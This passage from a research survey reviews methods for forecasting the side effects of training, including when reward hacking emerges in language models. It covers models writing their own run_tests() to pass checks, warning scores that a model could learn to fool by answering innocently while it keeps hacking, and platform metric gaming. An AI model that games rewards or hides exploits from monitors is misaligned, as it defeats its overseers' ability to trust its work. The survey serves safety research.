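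Forecasts of when exploitation would begin were rougher. Dividing about 280 by the expected rewards per step gives approximately the step at which it should begin. For run A this gave step 62, with a 90% range from 33 to 117, and exploitation began at step 40. In all six runs like those in the table, exploitation began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. Rewarding a flaw makes it more common, so rewards accumulate faster than the starting rate implies. The covariance rule also predicted onset too late in the example feed, for much the same reason.

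### Why a common flaw can fail to spread, or lose its lead

Exposure is close to the covariance rule. Suppose the model produces a flaw at rate *p*, the judge accepts the flaw at rate *a*, and the judge accepts a share *q* of all answers. The covariance between having the flaw and earning the reward is then

*p* × (*a* − *q*).

Exposure is *p* × *a*, so it leaves out *q*. The omission matters little on hard problems, where the more vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, so a flaw had to be rewarded more often than that to become more common. No flaw took hold in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, although some had as many as 9.4 expected rewards per step.

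The omission also helps explain the one failed forecast. The judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all answers, so the flaw had almost no advantage. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts *q* and adjusts for the spread of the rewards. It separated exploited from unexploited flaws slightly better than exposure did, but it also picked the wrong flaw in this run.

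Neither calculation is meant to predict whether one flaw will later replace another. In run A, "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps after "{" and had replaced it by the end of the run. Six of the 22 runs with exploitation had a second flaw of this kind, and in each the judge accepted it more often than the first. In the example feed, fabricated posts overtook the more common angry posts in the same way. A higher acceptance rate does not guarantee that a flaw will take over. In one run, the flaw with the higher rate disappeared from the model's answers before it could spread.

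The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues planted the flaws. Their original model produced one of the 14 known kinds in 19 of about 175,000 answers, so they added flawed answers to its fine-tuning data. These made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs, and 3% to 3.8% in runs like those in the table. Planting flaws is a good way to test whether frequency matters, but a developer would have to estimate the frequency of flaws that are naturally very rare. A flaw missing from a sample of 4,000 answers could still be rewarded up to 0.19 times per step. If the timing formula can be extrapolated that far, such a flaw could take hold after about 1,500 steps, five times the length of these runs.

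### When hacking takes over

A developer also has to choose a training recipe, which includes the order of the problems, the number of answers to each and the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts how long each recipe can run before the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

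SimHack simulates training without running a language model. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws answers at random, compares their rewards with the average for the same problem, and adjusts the probabilities. Rewarding a hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others, by amounts the simulator learns from real runs. Hacking begins at different times in identical real runs, so SimHack repeats each simulation 100 times and reports a distribution.

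The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast the results of eight recipes for a model with 4 billion. The models were solving programming problems with a loophole. The instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but never showed it, so a model could write its own easy version of the function.

Deng and colleagues compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. SimHack's forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85. Forecasts based on five real runs of each recipe were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. For one recipe both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because hacking never took over and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that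 recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs at forecasting the earliest onsets, which matter most to a cautious developer.

All eight recipes used the same starting model, so a forecast based only on how often that model hacks before training would have been identical for all eight, yet the actual onsets differed. Deng and colleagues also found that a starting model with more hacking could take longer to reach onset than one with less.

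Exposure can still work within a single run. The flaws there share the same problems, learning rate and number of answers, so their starting frequency and acceptance rate can determine which is exploited first. Those shared conditions differ between recipes and can change the result. In the exposure experiment, for example, easy problems prevented exploitation even though the starting models and judges were the same. A developer could use exposure to decide which flaw to repair and a simulator to choose the recipe, but neither team tested the two together.

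Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose the order of training problems. In real training, four orders chosen with it delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders, and the model wrote slightly more correct code before hacking began. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking start earlier, possibly because the hard problems then come together at the end, when there are few correct answers to compete with hacks. This explanation fits the finding that flawed answers took hold only on hard problems.

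Fitting the simulator took about 133 hours on graphics processors, and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves computing time after roughly three recipes. This excludes the time spent sampling about a million answers from the starting model. SimHack also needs earlier runs in which the same kind of hacking occurred and a program that can detect it, so it cannot forecast a hack that nobody has seen.

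### Forecasts from the training data

When developers fine-tune a model on examples, there may be no reward to analyse, so they have to forecast side effects from the examples themselves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors* for this kind of problem. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers. To find the vector for flattery, for example, researchers prompt the model to flatter, prompt it to avoid flattering, and subtract the average activity in the second case from the average in the first.

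*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning changed a model's personality. Adding a vector to the model's activity strengthened the corresponding trait and subtracting it weakened the trait, so the vectors cause the traits as well as indicate them. Before training, a developer could compare the answers in the training data with the model's own answers. If the training answers lie further along the flattery vector, training will probably make the model more flattering.

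Such a forecast requires the vector to keep representing the same trait during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that it does, because vectors taken from early in a model's pretraining still changed the same traits in the finished assistant. But developers can check only the traits for which they have made a vector.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which biases a model would pick up from training data that appears unrelated to them. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on sequences of numbers can bias a model towards pandas or Ronald Reagan. Wang and colleagues ran the training examples through the model without training it, and averaged its internal activity. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while asking for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table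 shows the share of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers that named the favoured item.

| Favoured item | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but far too small, and the one for New York City was in the wrong direction. The average error across the four was 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for predicting no change, a skill of only 0.12. On a larger model, the method predicted 23.2% for pandas, but training produced 63.4%. Even so, searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to read it revealed nothing.

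The forecast also depends on the multiple. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result". In their safety tests, where they show the results for several values, they reported the highest prediction even though another was closer to the outcome. If they did this throughout, the method could never forecast a decrease, because the highest prediction is always at least the starting rate, which is what a multiple of zero gives. That would explain the error for New York City.

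### A benchmark for forecasting misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues built a larger test of forecasts made from data, with more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. Leading language models did little better than guessing when asked directly, so the researchers built a forecaster that divides the task into parts.

An AI agent first searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how coherently the data push towards each kind of misbehaviour. For each kind, a simple statistical formula then combines four numbers: its score, the highest score for any misbehaviour, how often it emerged in earlier training runs, and how often the untrained model shows it.

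Chen and colleagues fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. Given one case where misbehaviour emerged and one where it did not, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. The best directly prompted model did so 65% of the time and a model fine-tuned for the task 68%, while guessing would achieve 50%. The forecaster's Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting the average rate, giving a skill score of about 0.22.

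Given the same four numbers, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases by risk almost as well, at 79%. But its probability estimates were poorly calibrated, and its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than always predicting the average rate.

The forecaster relies heavily on each dataset's highest score for any misbehaviour, which is the same for every kind of misbehaviour. It is therefore probably better at identifying dangerous datasets than at predicting which harm will follow. The distortion index has a similar weakness with unmeasured qualities.

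The benchmark also measures misbehaviour through multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed training examples that the forecaster had helped to flag, the models usually chose fewer bad answers. In simulated conversations, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The benchmark only covers fine-tuning on examples, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

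### Trying the change on another model

Developers can also test a change in a setting that requires fewer resources and measure its side effects there. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested this with 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured all the others. The side effects were typically about a quarter as large as the intended change. Some were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning models to be cooperative also made them more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

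Fine-tuning other models in the same way predicted these side effects best, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Instructing the model to display the trait, without training it, gave 0.58. Asking Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the changes gave about 0.35, and using correlations between the corresponding traits in people gave 0.32.

The training method matters too. The side effects of reinforcement learning had a rank correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning, even when both aimed at the same trait. A trial should therefore use the method the developer plans to use. However, Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so part of the disagreement between methods may be noise.

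Chen and colleagues found other models' results less useful. Their forecaster, which was given no information about the dataset's effects on any model, outperformed a language model that was given its effects on weaker models. One of the two studies ranked changes of every size, while the other predicted whether misbehaviour would pass a threshold in a stronger model. Trials on weaker models may be better for predicting the general pattern than for predicting which effects will pass that threshold.

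### Warnings during training

Other tools are used during training to look for signs of trouble before it becomes visible. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters against tests with three known loopholes. At intervals, they showed it a fixed set of programs that passed the tests without working. They asked the model whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and which loophole it used. Their PRIME score is the share of programs for which the model's replies gave strong evidence that it understood all three points.

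The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained rate of 25% at about step 164. The researchers offer 0.35 only as a descriptive threshold, so the result does not establish how often an alarm set at that level would give a false warning.

The score gives a developer information that counting hacks does not. Some checkpoints (saved versions of the model) had a high score but hacked less than 5% of the time, and 20 steps later the hacking rate averaged 37%. For checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time, the later average was only 25%.

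Beigi and colleagues then replaced the flawed tests with correct ones. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, so a developer who had watched only the model's behaviour would have thought the problem solved, but the PRIME score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Computing the score requires examples of exploits, so it may miss unfamiliar ones. The score also has to be kept out of training. If developers penalised high scores, the model might learn to give innocent replies and keep hacking, just as penalising a model's written reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

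*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning warning system that does not need examples of exploits. It runs 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint, averages the model's internal activity and measures how far the average lies along the direction for each trait. Like persona vectors, it only covers traits that someone has already found a direction for.

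### Side effects of steering

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without training through *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it answers. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For between a third and a half of the possible pairs of behaviours, steering one had the side effect of clearly changing the other.

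Similarity between the vectors for two behaviours cannot fully predict how changing one will affect the other, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects often are not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. In 18% to 26% of pairs with clear effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs.

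Ong and colleagues instead estimate what the steering vector *v* becomes as it passes through the model. They use ordinary answers to learn a table of numbers *W* that converts activity in an earlier layer into activity in a later one. For each behaviour, they also learn a list of numbers *r* that picks out the activity linked to it in the later layer. The forecast is *Wv* · *r*, the sum of the products of matching entries. If *Wv* is (1, −2) and *r* is (3, 1), the forecast is 3 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so the behaviour should increase.

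Among the tenth of effects that the method forecast to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always predicting the more common direction. The method does not estimate the sizes of effects, and it was worse at finding the largest ones than a simple list of the behaviours that steering usually changes most. The experiments added one vector to a model rather than training it, and training can change a model in more ways.

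### Tests at frontier scale

None of these researchers tested a forecast on a frontier-scale training run. Chen and colleagues included large models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but fine-tuned each on only 1,000 examples at a time. Hunter and colleagues used a model with 120 billion parameters, but fine-tuned it on just 50 examples per trait. The largest models used to test exposure and SimHack had 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively.

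The closest test comes from OpenAI, though it makes its forecasts after training and before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) have the new model write the next reply in recent ChatGPT conversations. They use the rate of each kind of misbehaviour in these replies as the forecast of its rate in the released model. They applied this method to several GPT-5 models, and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results.

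When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts. But on its main accuracy measure for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for a form of reward hacking that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved.

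A forecast at this stage can still prevent a harmful release, but it comes too late to prevent harm a model causes during training or testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What each tool needs and misses

| Tool | What it predicts | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The first flaw exploited, and roughly when | Samples from the starting model and tests of the judge | Later takeovers, and flaws absent from the samples |
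| SimHack | When hacking takes over under each recipe | Earlier runs with the same loophole | New kinds of hack |
| Persona vectors | Traits that fine-tuning will strengthen | Internal activity and a vector for each trait | Traits without a vector |
| Average activity on the training data | Hidden biases | The training data and internal activity | Size, and possibly every decrease |
| Dataset forecaster | The probability of each kind of misbehaviour | The dataset and results of earlier fine-tuning | Effects of reinforcement learning |
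| Trials on other models | Which traits change together | The same training on other models | Effects peculiar to one model |
| PRIME score | Whether hacking is about to spread | Checkpoints and examples of exploits | Unfamiliar exploits |
| Steering forecast | The direction of steering's side effects | Internal activity | Size |
| Deployment simulation | Rates of misbehaviour after release | The trained model and recent conversations | Harm before release, and some behaviour with tools |

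Most of these tools require access that only the developer has. The dataset forecaster is a partial exception because it needs the training data and the starting model's answers, but not the model's internal activity. An outside auditor could use it if the developer shared the data. Williams and colleagues also ran their simulation on a public collection of chats, and its forecasts were less accurate but still informative.

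The forecasts all predict what a model will do, but not who will be harmed. Depending on where people use the model, the same increase in false answers could waste a programmer's afternoon or injure someone who never used it.

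## Predicting side effects on platforms and in markets

A developer can train a copy of a language model and see what happens, but nobody can copy a platform's users or a market. Users and firms also respond to each change, so data collected beforehand don't include those responses.

### Why past records are not enough

Suppose a navigation app has never sent drivers down a certain side street. Its records show that the journey takes about 10 minutes, so it forecasts 10 minutes and sends 100 drivers that way. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, writes the outcome in this kind of situation as

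*Y* = μ(*H*) + β*A* + ε.

Here *Y* is the journey time, μ(*H*) is the time we would expect from past conditions *H*, *A* is the number of drivers the app sends, β is the delay each of them adds, and ε is random variation. *A* is always zero in the records, so we cannot estimate β from them, however long they are. But the journey will take 11 minutes if β is 0.01 and 20 minutes if it is 0.1.

A forecast's *deployment risk* is its average squared error once someone acts on it. In this example it is the variance of ε plus (100β)², so acting on the forecast adds 1 in the first case and 100 in the second. Schmitt proves that no method can identify deployment risk from passive records alone if β could take any value. The theorem concerns forecasting errors, but the same reasoning applies to side effects. If *Y* were the noise outside residents' windows, the records would not reveal β either.

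Acting on forecasts can also change which forecaster is most accurate. In another of Schmitt's examples, a bold forecaster predicts that a price will move by the full strength of a signal, and a cautious one predicts a quarter of that. Leaving out random variation, their average squared errors on past data are 0 and 0.56. But traders who act on a forecast push the price against it, and bolder forecasts lead to bigger trades. If each unit of forecast pushes the price back by one unit, the errors become 1 and 0.25. The cautious forecaster is more accurate whenever the push exceeds 0.6 units per unit of forecast.

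The remedy is to vary the action at random. If the app sends 0, 50 or 100 drivers on randomly chosen days, the slope of journey time against the number of drivers estimates β. Schmitt proves that this works for short-run effects that are linear, but congestion is often nonlinear. Past records are good enough when the action is small, because sending two drivers adds only 0.2 minutes to journey time even at the higher β.

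### How far a platform can change behaviour

A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and make the forecast wrong. In the 1950s other economists replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose announcing a traffic delay of *d* minutes keeps some drivers away, so that the actual delay is 30 − *d*/2 minutes. Announcing 10 minutes then produces a delay of 25, but announcing 20 produces a delay of 20, so the forecast is correct.

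An app that always announced the latest delay would go from 10 to 25, 17.5 and 21.25, and eventually settle at 20. Companies that keep retraining a model on fresh data do the same, and the process settles if people's responses are weak enough. The final model is the best one for the data it helps to create, although another model might have done better on the data *it* would have created. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber. A platform in this position could change its users a great deal without seeing any sign of it in its accuracy figures.

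A platform can predict people better by learning what they already like or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner measure a firm's ability to steer people by its *performative power*, the average change in their behaviour if the firm took whichever available action would change it most. In one of their models, competition from a second firm with an equally good service reduces this power to zero.

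Outsiders can estimate part of a firm's power over its users from the way it displays results. A search engine may score advertisements on a continuous scale, but the page has separate slots, so two advertisements with almost equal scores can end up in first and second place. Comparing clicks on such near-ties shows the effect of the slot itself. In one study of search advertising, moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to a base of about 0.023, an increase of 21%. Hardt and colleagues prove that the firm's power is at least as large as this effect, provided that what one person sees does not affect what another clicks.

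That condition is plausible for advertisements but less plausible for a feed, where people share and reply to one another's posts. The estimate is a minimum, so a low figure would not show that the firm is harmless. The estimate also does not show whether the effect is good or bad, because the extra clicks could go to a better product or a worse one.

### Short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes

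An organisation that runs an experiment can rarely wait years for the result. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several short-run measures into a forecast of the long-run outcome, called a surrogate index. The method needs an experiment that recorded the short-run measures and a separate dataset that recorded both those measures and the outcome. Researchers use the separate dataset to find a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures, then apply that formula to the people in the experiment. The difference between the average predictions for treated and untreated people is the forecast of the treatment's long-run effect.

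The method rests on three assumptions. Treated and untreated people must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the short-run measures, which is called *surrogacy*. And those measures must predict the outcome equally well in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with an effect of any size in either direction.

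The index was tested on a job training experiment in Riverside, California, which followed 5,445 welfare recipients for nine years. Training raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. The prediction formula came from three other places in California, and Riverside's later results were withheld from the prediction.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
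|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was nearly right, while assuming that the early effect would last gave almost double the true figure. After only one quarter, that simple assumption was much closer than the index. A forecaster in 1990 could not have known that six quarters would be enough, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have passed such checks. The index worked even though the third assumption failed its test. Employment in Riverside was about one point lower than the formula predicted, but an error shared by treated and untreated people cancels out when the two groups are compared.

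### When the stand-in rises and the outcome falls

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that won approval because it reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a stand-in measure that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse.

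For example, a hypothetical streaming service wants members to stay for a year and uses their daily viewing in the first two weeks as a proxy for retention. It tests a new ranking.

| Members | Share | Change in daily minutes | Retention gained per extra minute | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers | 60% | +10 | 0.1 points | +1 point |
| Light viewers | 40% | −5 | 1 point | −5 points |
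| All | 100% | +4 | 0.46 points | −1.4 points |

A forecast based only on the bottom row's averages for minutes and retention per minute would predict a retention gain of 4 × 0.46, or 1.84 points. Retention falls by 1.4 points because the ranking reduces minutes in the group where each minute affects retention more, and adds them in the other group. Forecasting the two groups separately gives the right answer, so the service could have avoided the error by recording who was a light viewer before the test.

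A treatment can also affect the final outcome in ways that the surrogate measure does not capture. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer drug that shrinks tumours but is toxic in the long run. Similarly, clickbait might increase viewing time now but reduce members' trust in the service. Analysing heavy and light viewers separately would not reveal that loss of trust.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with a higher stand-in must tend to have better outcomes. The treatment must not reduce the share of people above any level of the stand-in. At each level of the stand-in, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. A two-week test can check the second condition, and it would have exposed the problem here because fewer members would exceed the lowest viewing times.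 Checking the third requires the long-run outcome that the forecaster was trying to do without.

A correct average can hide harm to some people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) constructs a case in which the averages show no paradox, but the treatment harms some individuals. A forecast of who bears a side effect therefore has to be made separately for each group, and it can only cover groups recorded in the data.

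### Learning from hundreds of past experiments

Large platforms can use past experiments to check how well short-term measures predict long-term outcomes. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this for 1,098 variants of Netflix's recommendation software in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They report that an index based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time.

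This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. Always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The index gave that answer for about 86.5% of variants, so it must have disagreed with the 63-day results at least 7.5% of the time. The 63-day average also included the 14 days that the index used. Still, 79% of the variants that the index would have launched were significant improvements after 63 days, and none significantly harmed Netflix's own metric. The index missed 35% of the improvements.

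Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 experiments on a recommendation system to learn which combination of short-run measures best tracks a long-run one. They score a stand-in by

*r* / √(1 + *N*/*V*),

where *r* is the correlation between its true effects and the true long-run effects, *N* is the noise in a new experiment, and *V* is how much the stand-in's true effects vary between experiments. Suppose one measure has *r* = 0.8 and *N*/*V* = 8, and another has 0.4 and 0.44. Their scores are 0.27 and 0.33, so the less faithful measure is the better choice. With ten times as many users the noise falls tenfold, the scores become 0.60 and 0.39, and the choice reverses. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, applies a similar idea at Netflix, giving the main metric more weight as experiments become more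 informative.

The best combination scored 0.30 on held-out experiments. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as its creators assume, a stand-in's measured effect and the true long-run effect have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(score)/π, which is about 60% here. Many of those effects are tiny, and a company would normally act only on clear ones. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) reports stand-ins that were eight times as sensitive as the main metric and consistently moved in the same direction.

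Learned stand-ins are reliable only when new experiments resemble old ones, and using them can change which experiments teams run. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating for the Long Term*. A team might find that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60, and then game the day 7 metric by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 would improve, but it would no longer predict engagement on day 60.

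### Control groups and guardrails

Sigerson and colleagues report the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, pricing, and games that charge players too aggressively.

Platforms find such exceptions by keeping a random group of users on a different version for months or years. Short tests would have favoured the worse content in two such experiments, at Facebook and YouTube. Facebook weakened the parts of one group's ranking that demoted clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the control group's after three months.

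Long experiments also capture more of the effects that build slowly. On social media, ranking changes can take about a month to have half their eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, a two-week test captures 29% of the final effect and a three-month test captures 88%. An effect that eventually reaches 1% would pass a threshold of 0.5% after a month. The pace varies, however. In an advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

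Almost all of these outcomes are ones the company wants for itself, such as activity and revenue. The rarity of reversals is therefore weak evidence about effects on users' sleep or the politics of non-users. Long-lasting control groups, like the feed experiments, also miss effects that spread between users.

*Guardrail metrics* can cover some of what the main metric omits. A guardrail is a measure that a change must not worsen beyond a set limit, however much the main metric improves. It detects harm during a trial rather than forecasting it, and it can miss rare harms. If one user in 1,000 reports harassment, a test needs more than 400,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth increase in that rate, so a smaller test that finds no increase is weak evidence of safety.

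### Incentives to change the user

A platform can also check whether its software has an incentive to steer people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces two "unit tests", small checks of one behaviour. In one, a learning program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. The program is set to maximise only its current-round score, so it should defect. A program that cooperates is giving up points now to improve its future conditions, much as a feed might encourage users to develop interests that are easy to predict.

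Ordinary training passed the test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, and large populations of learners often failed. A constant cooperator earns 0 points per round and a constant defector earns −0.5, so selection can favour cooperators even though no learner looks ahead. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without population-based training.

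In a simulated news feed, population-based training also made users' interests drift faster and further. This result supports treating the tests as a warning, although Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation. They tried to fix the problem by repeatedly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of any investment would go to a different learner. This worked in both tests but not in the news feed. A platform's engineers may recreate the problem when they keep whichever version of the software raises engagement over several weeks, even if each version predicts only the next click.

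*Causal influence diagrams*, which Tom Everitt and colleagues have used to study incentives, can be used to examine the same question on paper. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. A recommender can have an incentive to change a user's interests only if arrows lead from its recommendations to those interests and on to its reward. If the developer instead rewards clicks predicted from the user's original interests, that path disappears. Krueger and colleagues add that a learner may never act on an incentive it has, so a test is useful as well as a diagram.

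Neither method covers harm that occurs without an incentive to cause it. A paper mill gains nothing from the river being dirty, so a diagram would show no incentive to pollute it.

### Simulated users

A platform can test a new ranking on simulated people before showing it to real ones, but the simulation needs a value for β, which may not be possible to estimate from past records. Survey participants simulated with GPT-4 ranked effects well but exaggerated their size. El and Zou's simulated shoppers had preferences among sales pitches similar to those of real people, but that test did not cover harm.

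Simulations have a mixed record of predicting the side effects of feeds. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated chronological feed favoured extreme posts. The real one on Facebook in 2020 showed more untrustworthy posts, which is consistent with the simulation, but far fewer uncivil ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things, but it suggests that a simulation can be right about one side effect of a ranking and misleading about a closely related one.

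### Forecasts of prices, incentive schemes and rules

Evidence from markets directly supports Schmitt's warning about passive records. Researchers compared a 21-month randomised experiment on Pandora's advertising with estimates from several standard statistical methods that did not use the random assignment. According to Sigerson and colleagues, those estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Schmitt also cites evidence that published patterns in share prices become less predictive once they are widely known.

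Forecasts built on experiments have done better. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual revenue over 18 months and found no detectable difference between the two estimates of the treatment's effect after the first month. Choosing whom to treat based on one to six months' revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. However, both this result and Riverside's concern the intended outcome, so neither tests a forecast about side effects.

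The multitask model has a mixed record in predicting the side effects of incentive schemes. It fits the rise in defects in Chinese factories but not the gains in unrewarded subjects in Indian schools, and private equity raised nursing-home staffing in some markets and lowered it in others, depending on local competition. The theory is useful for deciding what to measure, but a small trial is a safer way to predict the direction of an effect.

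Regulation is harder to check because a law usually applies to every firm at once, so any later assessment depends on an estimate of what would have happened without it. That estimate may be as uncertain as the original forecast. The monetary targets behind Goodhart's law are a discouraging precedent. A government could learn more by introducing a rule in randomly chosen areas first, but firms might move their pollution to other areas, so it would have to measure the damage there too.

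### Which features each tool has predicted

No tool has a good record of predicting who will bear a side effect. Most of these methods use records of users, customers or participants, which can leave out other people affected, such as the residents of the side street, who are not in the app's data. In the table, "in theory" marks a result that has been proved but not field-tested in this area.

| Tool | Direction | Size | Onset | Bearer |
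|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised actions | In theory | In theory | No | No |
| Breaks in a display | No | A minimum for possible change | No | No |
| Surrogate index | Yes, in Riverside | Yes, after six quarters | No | Only for recorded groups |
| Learned stand-ins | Often, for the company's own metric | Partly | No | No |
| Long-lasting control groups | For similar later changes | Roughly | Roughly | Users only |
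| Guardrail metrics | Detected, not predicted | Detected, not predicted | No | Only groups they measure |
| Incentive unit tests | In one simulation | No | No | No |
| Causal influence diagrams | Only whether an incentive exists | No | No | No |
| Simulated users | Often | Often too large | No | No |
| Economic models of incentives | In some settings | No | No | Sometimes |
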